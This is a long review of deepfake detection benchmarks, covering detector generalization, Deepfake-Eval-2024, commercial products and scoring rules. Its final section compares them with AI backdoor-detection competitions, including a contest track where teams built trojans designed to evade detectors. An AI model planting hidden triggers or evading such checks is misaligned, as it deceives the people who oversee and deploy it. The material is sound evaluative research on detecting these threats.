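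Direct evidence of what a detector gains from pretraining is limited. AntInternational compared several pretrained networks before entering NTIRE's deepfake contest and found that DINOv3 generalized best. In the other contest, Ant International found that larger models and higher resolution consistently helped. These tests only compare pretrained networks with one another. Training data also matters. INTSIG also relied on DINOv3 for generated images, but its AUC on distorted images averaged 0.913, compared with 0.972 for MICV, which had collected millions of training images.

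The other common technique is to pair each real picture or video frame with an autoencoder's copy of it and train the detector to treat the copy as fake. Many current generators end with a similar reconstruction step, so their output may contain the same traces that the autoencoder leaves. Smeu and colleagues' objection to such pairs still applies to generators that work differently.

Three of SAFE's leading teams used reconstruction but trained on very different ranges of fakes. The table gives their mean AUC by generator.

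| Team | Generators in its training data | Main network | Public generators | Held-back generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | Four, none of them in the contest | DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ISPL-Realynx | More than 45 | EfficientNet | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DASH | One, Wan 2.2 | DINOv2 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Trapeznikov and colleagues were struck by how well DASH did after training on a single generator, and concluded that the network and the training method matter as much as covering many generators. The held-back results support this conclusion less than the public results do. DASH's AUC was only 0.62 on two of the held-back generators. ISPL-Realynx, which trained on the widest range of fakes and used EfficientNet, had the smallest drop in performance. The organizers write that all the top performers used DINOv2, but their list of methods contradicts this.

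The best evidence for the newer methods is a comparison between GRIP-UNINA's detector and the organizers' baseline, an older detector. Each had trained on four generators, none of which appeared in the contest. The baseline's AUC was 0.74 and GRIP-UNINA's was 0.93. The number of training generators cannot explain this gap, but the detectors also differed in their network, training method and choice of generators, so the comparison does not show which change helped most. GRIP-UNINA's detector was still weak on re-filmed clips, where its AUC was 0.66.

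## How do detectors perform on fakes that circulate online?

Detectors with near-perfect scores on research datasets have done little better than guessing on deepfakes from social media. The main evidence is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of suspicious video, audio and images that people came across in 2024. Training on similar material helps a great deal, but a good detector from 2026 still misses about three quarters of the set's fake videos when it is set to flag no more than 1% of real ones.

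### Gathering and labeling the items

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the material for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that let people check suspicious media for free. Journalists and fact-checkers used its site from April 2024, and the general public from September. They submitted links or files, and X users could also request a check by tagging a bot. The researchers added posts that Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, had flagged as possibly manipulated.

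Earlier collections of online deepfakes came from searches for media labeled as deepfakes, so they missed fakes that passed as real. The new set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers removed duplicates and any videos or images without a realistic face.

Seven people labeled the items. They looked for the original source or a professional fact-check, and for visible signs of AI such as merged fingers or blurry lip movements. If no source established whether an image was real, it counted as fake if it had at least three such signs. The team discarded items it could not classify.

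The team used an extra rule for audio because a skilled impersonator can sound like a cloned voice. If sources didn't establish whether a recording was fake, the team labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors rated it fake.

### Nine published detectors

Chandra and colleagues chose three published detectors for each medium before seeing any results. They tested each detector, then trained it further on 60% of the collection and tested it again on the other 40%. The table gives the AUCs.

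| Medium | Detector | Original benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
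| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 or 0.73 |

The paper gives both figures for NPR after further training. The lower figure fits its statement that the image detectors gained 4.5% on average, but the higher one would imply a gain of about 15%.

AASIST's AUC of 0.43 means it tended to rate real speech as more suspicious than fake speech. All three audio detectors got their near-perfect scores on ASVspoof 2019, where many of the fakes could be identified by the length of the silence. Such shortcuts may also explain part of the collapse in performance on other media. Pagon and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress on deepfake benchmarks to shortcuts.

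If a detector could not process a file, for instance because it found a face in too few frames, the researchers left that file out of its score. These detectors would therefore be less useful than the table suggests to a user who needs an answer on every file.

### How large was the fall?

According to the paper's abstract, AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) repeats these figures as a loss of 45–50%, as does NIST's *GenAI* page on a 2026 deepfake evaluation, which gives that range for current detection systems.

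The audio and image figures match the detailed results, but the video figure does not. AUC fell by 34% for GenConViT, 43% for FTCN and 46% for Styleflow, an average of 41%. Two other statements in the text conflict with the results. One is that the highest AUC of any published detector was 0.58, although GenConViT reached 0.63. The other is that the video detectors gained an average of 57.6% from further training, although the average calculated from the results is 27%.

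A single mistake could explain all three discrepancies. Reversing a detector's scores turns an AUC of 0.63 into 0.37. If GenConViT's AUC had been 0.37, the average fall for video would be 50%, the highest AUC would be 0.58 and the average gain would be 58%. Perhaps the researchers first calculated the AUC with the scores reversed, then corrected the tables but not the text. The AUC of 0.63 fits GenConViT's other results, since it flagged 50% of the fake videos and only 31% of the real ones.

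Even a correct percentage would be misleading, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector whose AUC falls by half, from 1.00 to 0.50, can no longer tell fakes from real items, but a reader who sees only the percentage may assume that it still works about half as well.

A more informative measure is how much of its advantage over guessing each detector lost. FTCN's advantage was 0.37 on its original benchmark and zero on the new one, a loss of 100%. GenConViT's fell from 0.46 to 0.13, a loss of 72%. The average loss across the nine detectors was 93%. The abstract overstates the percentage fall for video, but still makes the detectors' failure seem much milder than it was.

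### Were the data or the methods at fault?

For audio, the training data seem to have been the main problem. AASIST's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 after further training with no change to its design, and the other two audio detectors also improved greatly. Further training also narrowed the video detectors' accuracy gap on diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. GenConViT and FTCN had been on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from such models than on other videos, and afterward the gap was 5%.

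But the image detectors hardly improved, and the training method mattered. UFD keeps the weights of a large pretrained network fixed and trains only a single layer on top. After further training, it labeled every image fake, so its 63% accuracy simply matched the share of fakes in the test set.

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, three graduate students at Georgia Tech, got much better results on the same images in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). They used the benchmark's own split of 1,161 training images and 789 test images. Their best detector had an accuracy of 81% and an AUC of 0.89. The leading commercial detector's published accuracy was 82%, but a one-point difference on 789 test images could easily be chance.

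Castaneda and colleagues credit better hyperparameters, the settings that control training. One is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the network's weights. For one network, lowering the initial learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised accuracy from 61% to 84% on images set aside for tuning.

Besides changing the settings, they tried different pretrained networks and trained all of the weights, because training only the last layer had given worse results. Their 18-point improvement over UFD therefore came from a different training method as well as better tuning. It also shows that Chandra and colleagues' results for the image detectors are a poor guide to how well a detector could perform with the same data.

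Some failures require a different detector design. Many video detectors are designed for videos that are fake throughout and in which only faces have been altered. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17% lower on videos with altered objects, places or bodies. Further training reduced the first gap to 17% but widened the second to 35%. Training on more altered backgrounds will not help a detector that examines only faces.

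Even after further training, the audio detectors were 18% less accurate on recordings with background music, and they missed many more of the fakes. This is a serious weakness because forgers often add music. Accuracy was also 7% lower on recordings in languages other than English.

The results after further training may be too optimistic, because the training and test items came from the same collection. Its real videos averaged 97 seconds and its fakes 60 seconds, and the most common resolution was 1,280 × 720 pixels for real videos but 576 × 720 for fakes. A detector could tell them apart by traces of these differences rather than by signs of fakery. Both sets also date from 2024, so the scores do not measure how well the same detectors would handle fakes from 2025.

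### The best commercial products in 2024

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 detectors from seven companies that were partners of TrueMedia.org, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. The companies had no access to the test items, and the researchers used the latest versions available in December 2024. To save money, they ran all the detectors on part of the collection and only the best three for each medium on all of it. Their contracts barred them from saying which company achieved which result.

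The best video detection product was 78% accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. The second-best was 66% accurate and the third 59%, while answering "real" every time would have been 53% accurate. GenConViT was 75% accurate after further training, which is better than the second-best product, although that figure comes from only 40% of the collection. Among image detection products, the one with the highest AUC (0.90) was 82% accurate, and another with an AUC of 0.88 was 86% accurate.

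In audio, the best commercial detector was 89% accurate and had an AUC of 0.93. These figures are probably too high because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels. When sources were inconclusive, a cloned voice that the commercial detectors missed could not enter the collection as a fake, which removed some of the cases these products would have gotten wrong. The audio detectors that were given further training learned from the same labels, so their scores may be inflated too.

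The researchers estimated that trained human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, a level none of the products reached. They based the estimate on a second check of a tenth of the items, in which the team leader disagreed with less than 10% of the original labels. But two people who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy. The analysts also had the advantage of being able to search the web for an item's source, while a detector had only the file.

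### How typical were the items?

People submitted these items, both real and fake, because something about them seemed suspicious. A detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary holiday videos and news clips. Nearly half of the videos were fake, a much larger share than on a typical social media site. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how a detector would perform for a fact-checker than to how it would perform on every upload to a platform.

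It may also leave out some of the hardest fakes. Nobody would submit a deepfake so convincing that it aroused no suspicion, and the labelers discarded items they couldn't identify as real or fake. They also relied partly on visible and audible flaws, so fakes with such flaws were more likely to be included.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) objects more broadly that a benchmark can be valid for what it measures and still not support the claims people base on it. For example, a vendor selling protection against impostors on video calls would need evidence that its product stops actual attacks. A good score on recorded clips, even ones from social media, would not be enough.

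### Newer detectors on the same benchmark

Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the detector they evaluated. The detector comes from an ongoing online competition in which some participants earn rewards for detectors and others for fakes that the detectors miss. BitMind trains the winning designs further and turns them into a product.

On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on video, without being trained specifically for that benchmark. This supports the view that suitable data from elsewhere can close much of the gap. But the competition scores detectors partly on public benchmarks, so participants may have tuned their entries to data of this kind.

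BitMind compared its results with the anonymous companies' published scores, 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video, rather than running their products itself. Those products were more than a year older than BitMind's. BitMind's advantage on images is within the margin of error, and its advantage on video is small. At the default threshold, its video detector was 73% accurate, compared with 78% for the best commercial product of 2024.

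Miyachi and Uys report detection rates at a threshold that allows false alarms on only 1% of real items. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. The same image detector caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage, the older benchmark whose real and generated pictures differed in compression and size.

The company argues that constant retraining is the solution. It tested three successive versions of its detectors on output from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. Unlike the November version, the later versions had trained on material from these generators, so the improvement comes from fresh data and any design changes rather than better generalization.

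Miyachi and Uys also tried the April detectors on fakes that competition participants made in late June and early July. The detectors caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. This was a demanding test because the participants had an incentive to evade detection, but it included no real items, so it didn't measure false alarms. At the same threshold, the video detector had flagged 14% of the real videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as fake.

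### Named products on 100 hard images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared five named commercial services with 24 freely available detectors and seven general-purpose AI models that can analyze images. The researchers, who work at universities and colleges in Portugal and India, hand-picked 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The set includes photographs with small AI edits and selfies that are genuine except for a swapped face. The table shows the commercial services, the free detector with the highest AUC (DRCT) and the general-purpose model with the highest AUC (Claude Opus 4.8).

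| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 99% | 86% |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35% | 100% |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30% | 100% |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 84% | 90% |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25% | 100% |
| DRCT | 0.866 | 35% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.791 | 35% | 100% |

The commercial services varied widely in how many fakes they caught. TruthScan and Hive usually scored fakes higher than real images, but they flagged few of the fakes at the threshold of 0.5 that Deshmukh and colleagues applied to every detector. Most of the 24 free detectors were much weaker. Their median AUC was 0.57, and nine were below 0.5, which is chance level. One named after NTIRE's 2026 deepfake contest had an AUC of 0.750, while the leading entries in that contest scored around 0.9 on the contest's images.

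The false alarm rates are very uncertain because the benchmark has only 21 real photographs. A service that wrongly flags 13% of real images would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 21. The images were also unusually small, which removes fine detail that some detectors need. Of the 100 images, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. Deshmukh and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, so its results are better for finding weaknesses than for predicting accuracy on ordinary uploads.

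### The US government's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tests commercial products that verify people's identity online. Its first series of tests covered matching selfies to identity documents, checking the documents themselves, and detecting presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows the camera, for example, a mask or a photograph of another person. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that products differed widely in how well they detected these attacks. As a group, the products that detected attacks did better than those that checked documents but far worse than those that matched faces.

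The second series, RIVR-2, added deepfake detection. In *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, Singal (2026) reported in October that DHS has given details of its benchmarks for all four tasks and plans to publish results by product name in RIVR-3. Named results would let buyers compare products without relying on vendors' figures. They would be weaker evidence of how the products perform on social media, because an identity check usually involves one face in front of a camera, while the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 include crowds, political speeches and altered scenery.

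## Does the scoring rule pick the detector a user needs?

The scoring rule often does not pick the detector a user needs. A different rule can produce a different winner, even when the competition's test items closely resemble the material the user will meet. Users can also learn little from the most common rules about how well a detector works when fakes are rare.

### Four rules, four winners

Suppose four detectors score the same 100 fakes and 100 real clips. To keep the arithmetic simple, each detector gives only two scores, one high and one low. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 for balanced accuracy. The last column gives the share of fakes a detector can catch while flagging at most 1% of real clips.

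| Detector | Its two scores | Fakes scored high | Real clips scored high | Log loss | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.15 | 85 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 85% | 0% |
| B | 0.40, 0.05 | 92 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0.99, 0.01 | 88 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 88% | 0% |
| D | 0.95, 0.40 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75% | 50% |

A has the best log loss because its confidence matches its accuracy. B ranks the clips best, but it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5 because both its scores are below that. C has the best balanced accuracy, although it is far too confident. D misses half of the fakes, but it is the only one that can flag clips while flagging fewer than 8% of the real ones.

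A user with some labeled clips should choose B over A and C. With the threshold lowered to 0.2, B catches more fakes than either and raises fewer false alarms. A platform that scans millions of uploads would need D.

Facebook's challenge produced a similar split. Of the five winners, Seferbekov had the best log loss on the clips found on the internet, but other teams had the best precision at all three levels of recall that Dolhansky and colleagues reported. Eighteen Years Old led at the lowest level, NTechLab at the middle one and WM at the highest. The lead at the lowest level was tiny. If half of the found clips were fake, Eighteen Years Old raised about four false alarms at that level, while NTechLab and Seferbekov each raised about five.

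### What an alarm is worth when fakes are rare

The base rate is the share of fakes among everything a detector examines. GRIP-UNINA, which won SAFE's video contest, caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real clips. At a base rate of 50%, with 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real clips, it would raise 840 correct alarms and 120 false ones, so about 88% of its alarms would be right.

Now suppose only one clip in a thousand is fake. Among a million clips, the detector still catches 840 of the 1,000 fakes, but it also flags 119,880 of the 999,000 real clips (12%). Only about 0.7% of the clips it flags are fake.

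An alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by the share of fakes caught divided by the false positive rate, here 0.84/0.12 = 7. Odds of 1 to 1 become 7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 7 to 999. For half of its alarms to be right at the lower base rate, the detector would have to keep catching 84% of the fakes while flagging only about one real clip in 1,200 instead of one in eight.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the percentage of fakes caught and a one-point drop in the percentage of real clips flagged, even if real clips outnumber fakes by 999 to 1. In SAFE, DASH caught 77% of the fakes and flagged 10% of the real clips, so an alarm multiplied the odds that a clip was fake by 7.7. Its balanced accuracy was two points below the winner's, but its alarms would be right slightly more often than the winner's at any base rate. The difference is small enough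 to be chance, and neither detector could be used to scan ordinary uploads.

#### Facebook's weighted precision

Most test sets contain far more fakes than ordinary traffic does, and a test set with a realistic mix would have to be enormous. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore proposed correcting the precision afterward:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes flagged in the test, and FP is the number of real clips flagged. If there are x real clips for every fake in ordinary traffic and y for every fake in the test, then α = x/y, and each false alarm in the test counts as α false alarms in use. If the test has equal numbers of fakes and real clips, and one clip in a thousand in ordinary traffic is fake, then y is 1 and α is 999. The SAFE winner's weighted precision is then 840/(840 + 999 × 120), or 0.7% again.

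The Facebook researchers plotted their results with α set to 100, and precision fell steeply as false alarms increased. Even that value is low, since they thought fakes might make up less than one in a million real-world videos. The correction also adjusts only for the number of real clips, not for what kind of clips they are. If ordinary uploads confuse a detector more than the test's real clips do, weighted precision will still be too high.

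They nevertheless ranked the entrants by log loss, because weighted precision can be extremely small and noisy. If a detector flags 500 fakes and none of 5,000 real clips, its weighted precision is 100% for any α. A single false alarm would lower it to 83% with α at 100 and to 0.05% with α at a million, so a prize could depend on one odd clip.

They also argued that a contest needs only a relative measure. That is a good defense if log loss and weighted precision rank detectors similarly, as they did on the clips made for the challenge. When Hazirbas and colleagues calculated weighted precision on 4,945 of those clips, NTechLab ranked first, Seferbekov fourth and The Medics fifth, the same as their log loss ranks on the clips made for the challenge. The choice of rule mattered more on the found clips, where different detectors led on log loss and precision.

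### Results at low false positive rates

Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no detector in SAFE's video contest was usable at a false positive rate below 1%. They concluded that detectors are still far from able to scan the internet for synthetic video without giving users too many false alarms.

The test was too small to measure much lower false positive rates anyway. With 1,064 real clips, a 1% rate is about 11 false alarms. If a detector flags none of n real items, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.3% for a test of this size. Supporting a claimed rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real items with no false alarms.

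The Inclusion 2024 contest drew 1,500 teams and ranked them by AUC. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge*, also report how many fakes of unseen types the leading detectors caught at fixed false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.4% | 41.3% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 22.8% |

The runner-up was already ahead at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the winner was the better choice only for someone who could accept fairly frequent false alarms. According to Zhang and colleagues, users in practice need rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which are lower than any the contest reported. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if one item in 1,000 were fake, only about 2% of the runner-up's alarms would be right.

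AUC can easily miss such a reversal. It equals the share of fakes caught, averaged over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and most of those rates are higher than any platform would accept. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so the difference between catching every fake at those rates and catching none contributes at most 0.01 to AUC.

### Why a threshold stops working

A detector's threshold is set using its scores on known material. Suppose real photographs score around 0.1 and familiar fakes around 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them well. A new generator leaves fainter traces, and its fakes score around 0.3. They still rank above the photographs, so the AUC stays high, but the detector misses nearly all of them. Unfamiliar real material can cause the opposite problem. If heavy compression raises the scores of real photographs to 0.6, the detector flags them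 as fake.

In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested their detector, FOX, on 33 generators that were not in its training data. On images from one of these, Adobe's Firefly, FOX had an AUC of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 58.7% at a threshold of 0.5.

Most of those errors must have been missed fakes. False alarms lowered accuracy by a similar amount for every generator, because the researchers used the same real photographs each time. Average accuracy was 89.8%, so false alarms can account for at most about 10 of the 41 points lost on Firefly. The detector must have missed at least 60% of the Firefly images, even though it usually scored them above real photographs.

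A lower threshold would have recovered many of these, but it would not have helped with FLUX.2 Klein, another of the 33 generators, on which FOX had an AUC of 0.54 and an accuracy of 53.8%. The two failures look alike if only accuracy is reported. AUC shows that a user could fix the first by changing the threshold, while the second would require a better detector.

SAFE's results suggest that no single adjustment would suit every detector. Between the main task and the one with post-processed clips, ISPL-Realynx's false positive rate rose from 16% to 41%, while the share of fakes it caught fell only from 86% to 82%. GRIP-UNINA's detector mostly missed more fakes, catching 66% instead of 84%, while its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Its errors also varied with the type of post-processing. Adding noise made it miss more fakes without increasing its false positive rate, whereas blurring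 increased both kinds of error.

A user can restore a chosen false positive rate with only real items from the new source, but also needs fakes from that source to measure how many the detector still catches. Users often will not know that a new generator has appeared until its fakes have already got past the detector.

### Should entrants submit a verdict or a score?

SAFE required a verdict of real or fake on each clip to imitate actual use, where somebody has to act on the result. A journalist who downloads a detector also gets its threshold, the cutoff score that separates real from fake. If that threshold doesn't work on new material, the detector will mislabel clips, even if it correctly ranks them by how likely they are to be fake. A contest that scores only the ranking gives teams no reason to work on this problem.

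The two NTIRE contests used AUC instead. Gushchin and colleagues preferred it to accuracy and the F1 score because those measures require converting entrants' scores into yes-or-no answers at a predefined cutoff. The right cutoff also depends on the base rate and on the harm each kind of error does, which differ between a newsroom and a social network. Any rule that scores yes-or-no answers has to include some weighting of the two errors, and balanced accuracy weights them as if half the material were fake and both errors were equally bad. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that many SAFE entries had roughly equal rates of misses and false alarms. That suits the contest's rule, but a platform would have to reset the threshold.

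The choice of scoring rule made little difference to SAFE's ranking, since the top two teams would have kept their places under AUC. The organizers could check this because they had collected a score as well as a decision for each clip. Requiring both takes entrants almost no extra work, and it lets organizers tell whether a detector ranks clips poorly or just uses a poor threshold.

Teams build their detectors to suit the scoring rule. Hopf and colleagues report that INTSIG, which came second in NTIRE's deepfake contest, trained two of its five models partly on a measure that rewards ranking fake-real pairs correctly. In NTIRE's other contest, the team PSU used a weighted sum of AUC on distorted and undistorted images to decide when to stop training. Neither measure rewards a team for making its detector work at a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

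AUC also depends on whether organizers pool groups of images or score each group separately. Suppose a detector gives sharp real images 0.1 and sharp fakes 0.4, but gives blurred real images 0.5 and blurred fakes 0.8. The AUC is 1 within each group, but if the groups are equally large and the organizers pool them, it falls to 0.75 because the sharp fakes score below the blurred real images. NTIRE's contest on generated images pooled all the distorted images, so its AUC penalized scores that shifted from one distortion to another. Averaging a separate AUC for each group, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues did, hides such shifts, although they would cause errors for a user who applies a single threshold.

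### Scoring by the average or by the worst group

FOX's mean AUC over the 33 generators was 0.961, despite its near-total failure on FLUX.2 Klein. Going from perfect detection to guessing on one generator lowers the mean by only 0.015. But a forger who knows of the weakness can use FLUX.2 Klein every time.

An average also depends on which groups the organizers include. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained four rival detectors on FOX's data. The best two were B-Free and DINO-MAC, the design ShallowReal used to win NTIRE's deepfake contest. DINO-MAC led 0.937 to 0.914 on the 14 generators in the main comparison. The two were level over all 33 generators, and B-Free led 0.888 to 0.856 on the 14 released since December 2024.

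The alternative is to rank each detector by its score on the group where it does worst. The table gives AUCs for five of SAFE's leading teams. The last column comes from the separate task on post-processed clips.

| Team | All clips in the main task | Worst real source | Worst generator | Worst post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ISPL-Realynx | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
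| DASH | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LEmma1727 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Trustbees | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

GRIP-UNINA would still have won if teams had been ranked by their score on their worst real source or worst generator. ISPL-Realynx, second by overall AUC, would have come last in the ranking by worst real source because of its score on the dashcam footage. The published list omits one of the 21 real sources, so a team's true worst score could be lower.

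Worst-group scoring also has weaknesses. SAFE had only about 50 real clips per source, which gives each source's AUC a standard error of roughly 0.02. If a detector were equally good on 20 sources, chance alone would typically put its lowest score about 0.04 below its true level. That cannot explain a score of 0.49, but it could easily reorder teams whose worst scores are close. The ranking also depends on how finely the organizers divide the data, and one unusual group can decide it. A bank that checks selfies, for example, has no reason to reject ISPL-Realynx's detector because of its score on dashcam footage.

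The case for looking at a detector's worst group is stronger when the groups are people, because people cannot switch groups to avoid its errors. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, Trinh and Liu (2021) tested three popular detectors on sets of faces balanced by race and gender, and found error rates that differed by up to 10.7% between subgroups. They identify the training data as one cause. Face swaps between people of different races or genders tend to look irregular, and a detector trained on them can learn a false link between certain faces and forgery.

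All five winners of Facebook's challenge had their lowest weighted precision on actors with the darkest skin type, according to Hazirbas and colleagues. NTechLab's weighted precision for that group was still about as high as Seferbekov's for all actors. Seferbekov's detector won the prize, but NTechLab's would have ranked above it on these clips by either average or worst-group precision. All of these clips were made for the challenge, though, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by skin type for the found clips.

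## Do AI safety benchmarks fail in the same ways?

Some safety benchmarks, especially those that test detectors, fail in much the same ways as synthetic media competitions. The closest parallel is competitions to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model. In both, detectors often did badly on unfamiliar kinds of data, and there is little sign of leaderboard overfitting. The parallel is weaker for tests of how a model itself behaves, and it doesn't hold when the model recognizes the test.

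### How the backdoor competitions work

A model with a backdoor, also called a trojan, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier might label road signs correctly except when a sign has a certain sticker on it. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they rarely include the trigger. A backdoor detector examines the model and outputs the probability that it has a backdoor. Competitions for these detectors work like those for synthetic media, except that the detectors classify whole models instead of clips.

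IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the largest effort, TrojAI, in 2020. The organizers built 19,264 models for it and poisoned about half of them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). The models include image classifiers, cybersecurity tools and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Most rounds had three sets of models. Teams received the training set with its labels. The test set was public in the sense that teams could see their scores on it, and the organizers ran the best detectors on a private holdout set. Teams submitted code, which NIST ran without network access. NIST did not release the test models, so nobody could examine them by hand.

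The early rounds used log loss, with a target of 0.345, about half the loss of a detector that always answers 0.5. As in Facebook's challenge, log loss encouraged teams to move their predictions toward 0.5. The organizers later used AUC as well.

### Good in one round, poor in the next

For the February 2021 round, on image classifiers, the evaluators compared detectors' results on the training, test and holdout sets. Detectors often did better on the training set than on the other two, so they had overfitted the training data to some extent. But they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, even though teams had been seeing their test scores. This agrees with the study of 120 Kaggle competitions, but the evidence is weaker because Reese and colleagues plot only three teams from one round. They also report that stacking several detectors improved test scores,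 while holdout results varied.

Detectors carried over poorly from one round to another. The evaluators took three rounds on image classifiers, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the other rounds' models:

- ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from August and February.
- TrinitySRITrojAI's February detectors did well on February's models but poorly on the earlier ones.
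- Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved with time. Its August detectors did poorly on February's models, but some of its February detectors also did well on August's models and reasonably on December's.

The organizers meant the rounds to get harder, which could explain why old detectors failed on new models, but not why new detectors failed on old ones. Those failures point to distribution shift. Much as with synthetic media, a detector can fail on unfamiliar material even when the same organizers made that material for the same task.

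February's scores did little to predict the difference between the last two teams. Ten of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's better detectors had an average AUC of 0.902 and an average log loss of 0.326. Four of TrinitySRITrojAI's averaged 0.912 and 0.368. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors, which generalized worse, had a slightly better AUC but a worse log loss.

Moving a technique to another type of model was harder still. According to Reese and colleagues, techniques that work on image models often fail on language models, and adapting to each new domain took teams a lot of work.

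### Near-perfect scores in 2022

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with a prize pool of $50,000. The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, divided evenly into training, validation and test sets. The organizers withheld the test labels and allowed each team only five submissions to the final test, according to the track's entry page, *Trojan Detection Challenge*.

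The winner, Exness, had an AUC of 0.9998, while three well-known detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.74. In another track, teams competed to make backdoors that were hard to detect. For a final round, the organizers used one of the three best methods to put backdoors in half of 1,000 new networks. The well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these networks, but two teams reached an AUC of 1.00.

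Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a backdoor can fool every existing detector and still be easy to find with a new one. The results are much less informative about how a detector would handle unfamiliar backdoors, because the training and test networks in the main detection track came from the same process, with the same four image collections and the same two kinds of trigger. Most winning teams also used different methods for different image collections and network designs. A private test set drawn from the same process as the training set protects against leaderboard overfitting but does not test for distribution shift.

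The track for making backdoors also had a flaw in its scoring. Teams tried to lower the AUC of the organizers' detectors as far as possible, and some pushed it below 0.5. Reversing such a detector's scores would have made it better than chance, so the rule rewarded entries that were detectable in a different way. Even allowing for this, the winning entries were harder to detect than the organizers' own.

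### Did backdoor detectors learn shortcuts?

Exness won by calculating simple statistics for the weights in each layer and training a simple model on them. This method needed neither the trigger nor any pictures. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) got good results on many backdoor benchmarks with a similar approach. They treated individual weights as features, picked the 1,000 that best separated clean from poisoned training models, and fitted a linear classifier to them.

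Most of TrojAI's image and language models started from public pretrained models, so the researchers first subtracted the original weights, leaving only what later training had changed. When networks are trained from random starting weights, the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so weights in the same position can play different roles in two networks. Without a correction for this, the classifier sometimes did little better than guessing. Sorting each layer's weights by value helped greatly.

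It isn't clear that these classifiers detect backdoors themselves. In a TrojAI round from September 2022, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weights did not separate poisoned models from clean ones at all, although a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. Yet when they gave a classifier the size of the weights in each layer, it labeled 64% of held-out models correctly. They had no strong explanation for why that worked.

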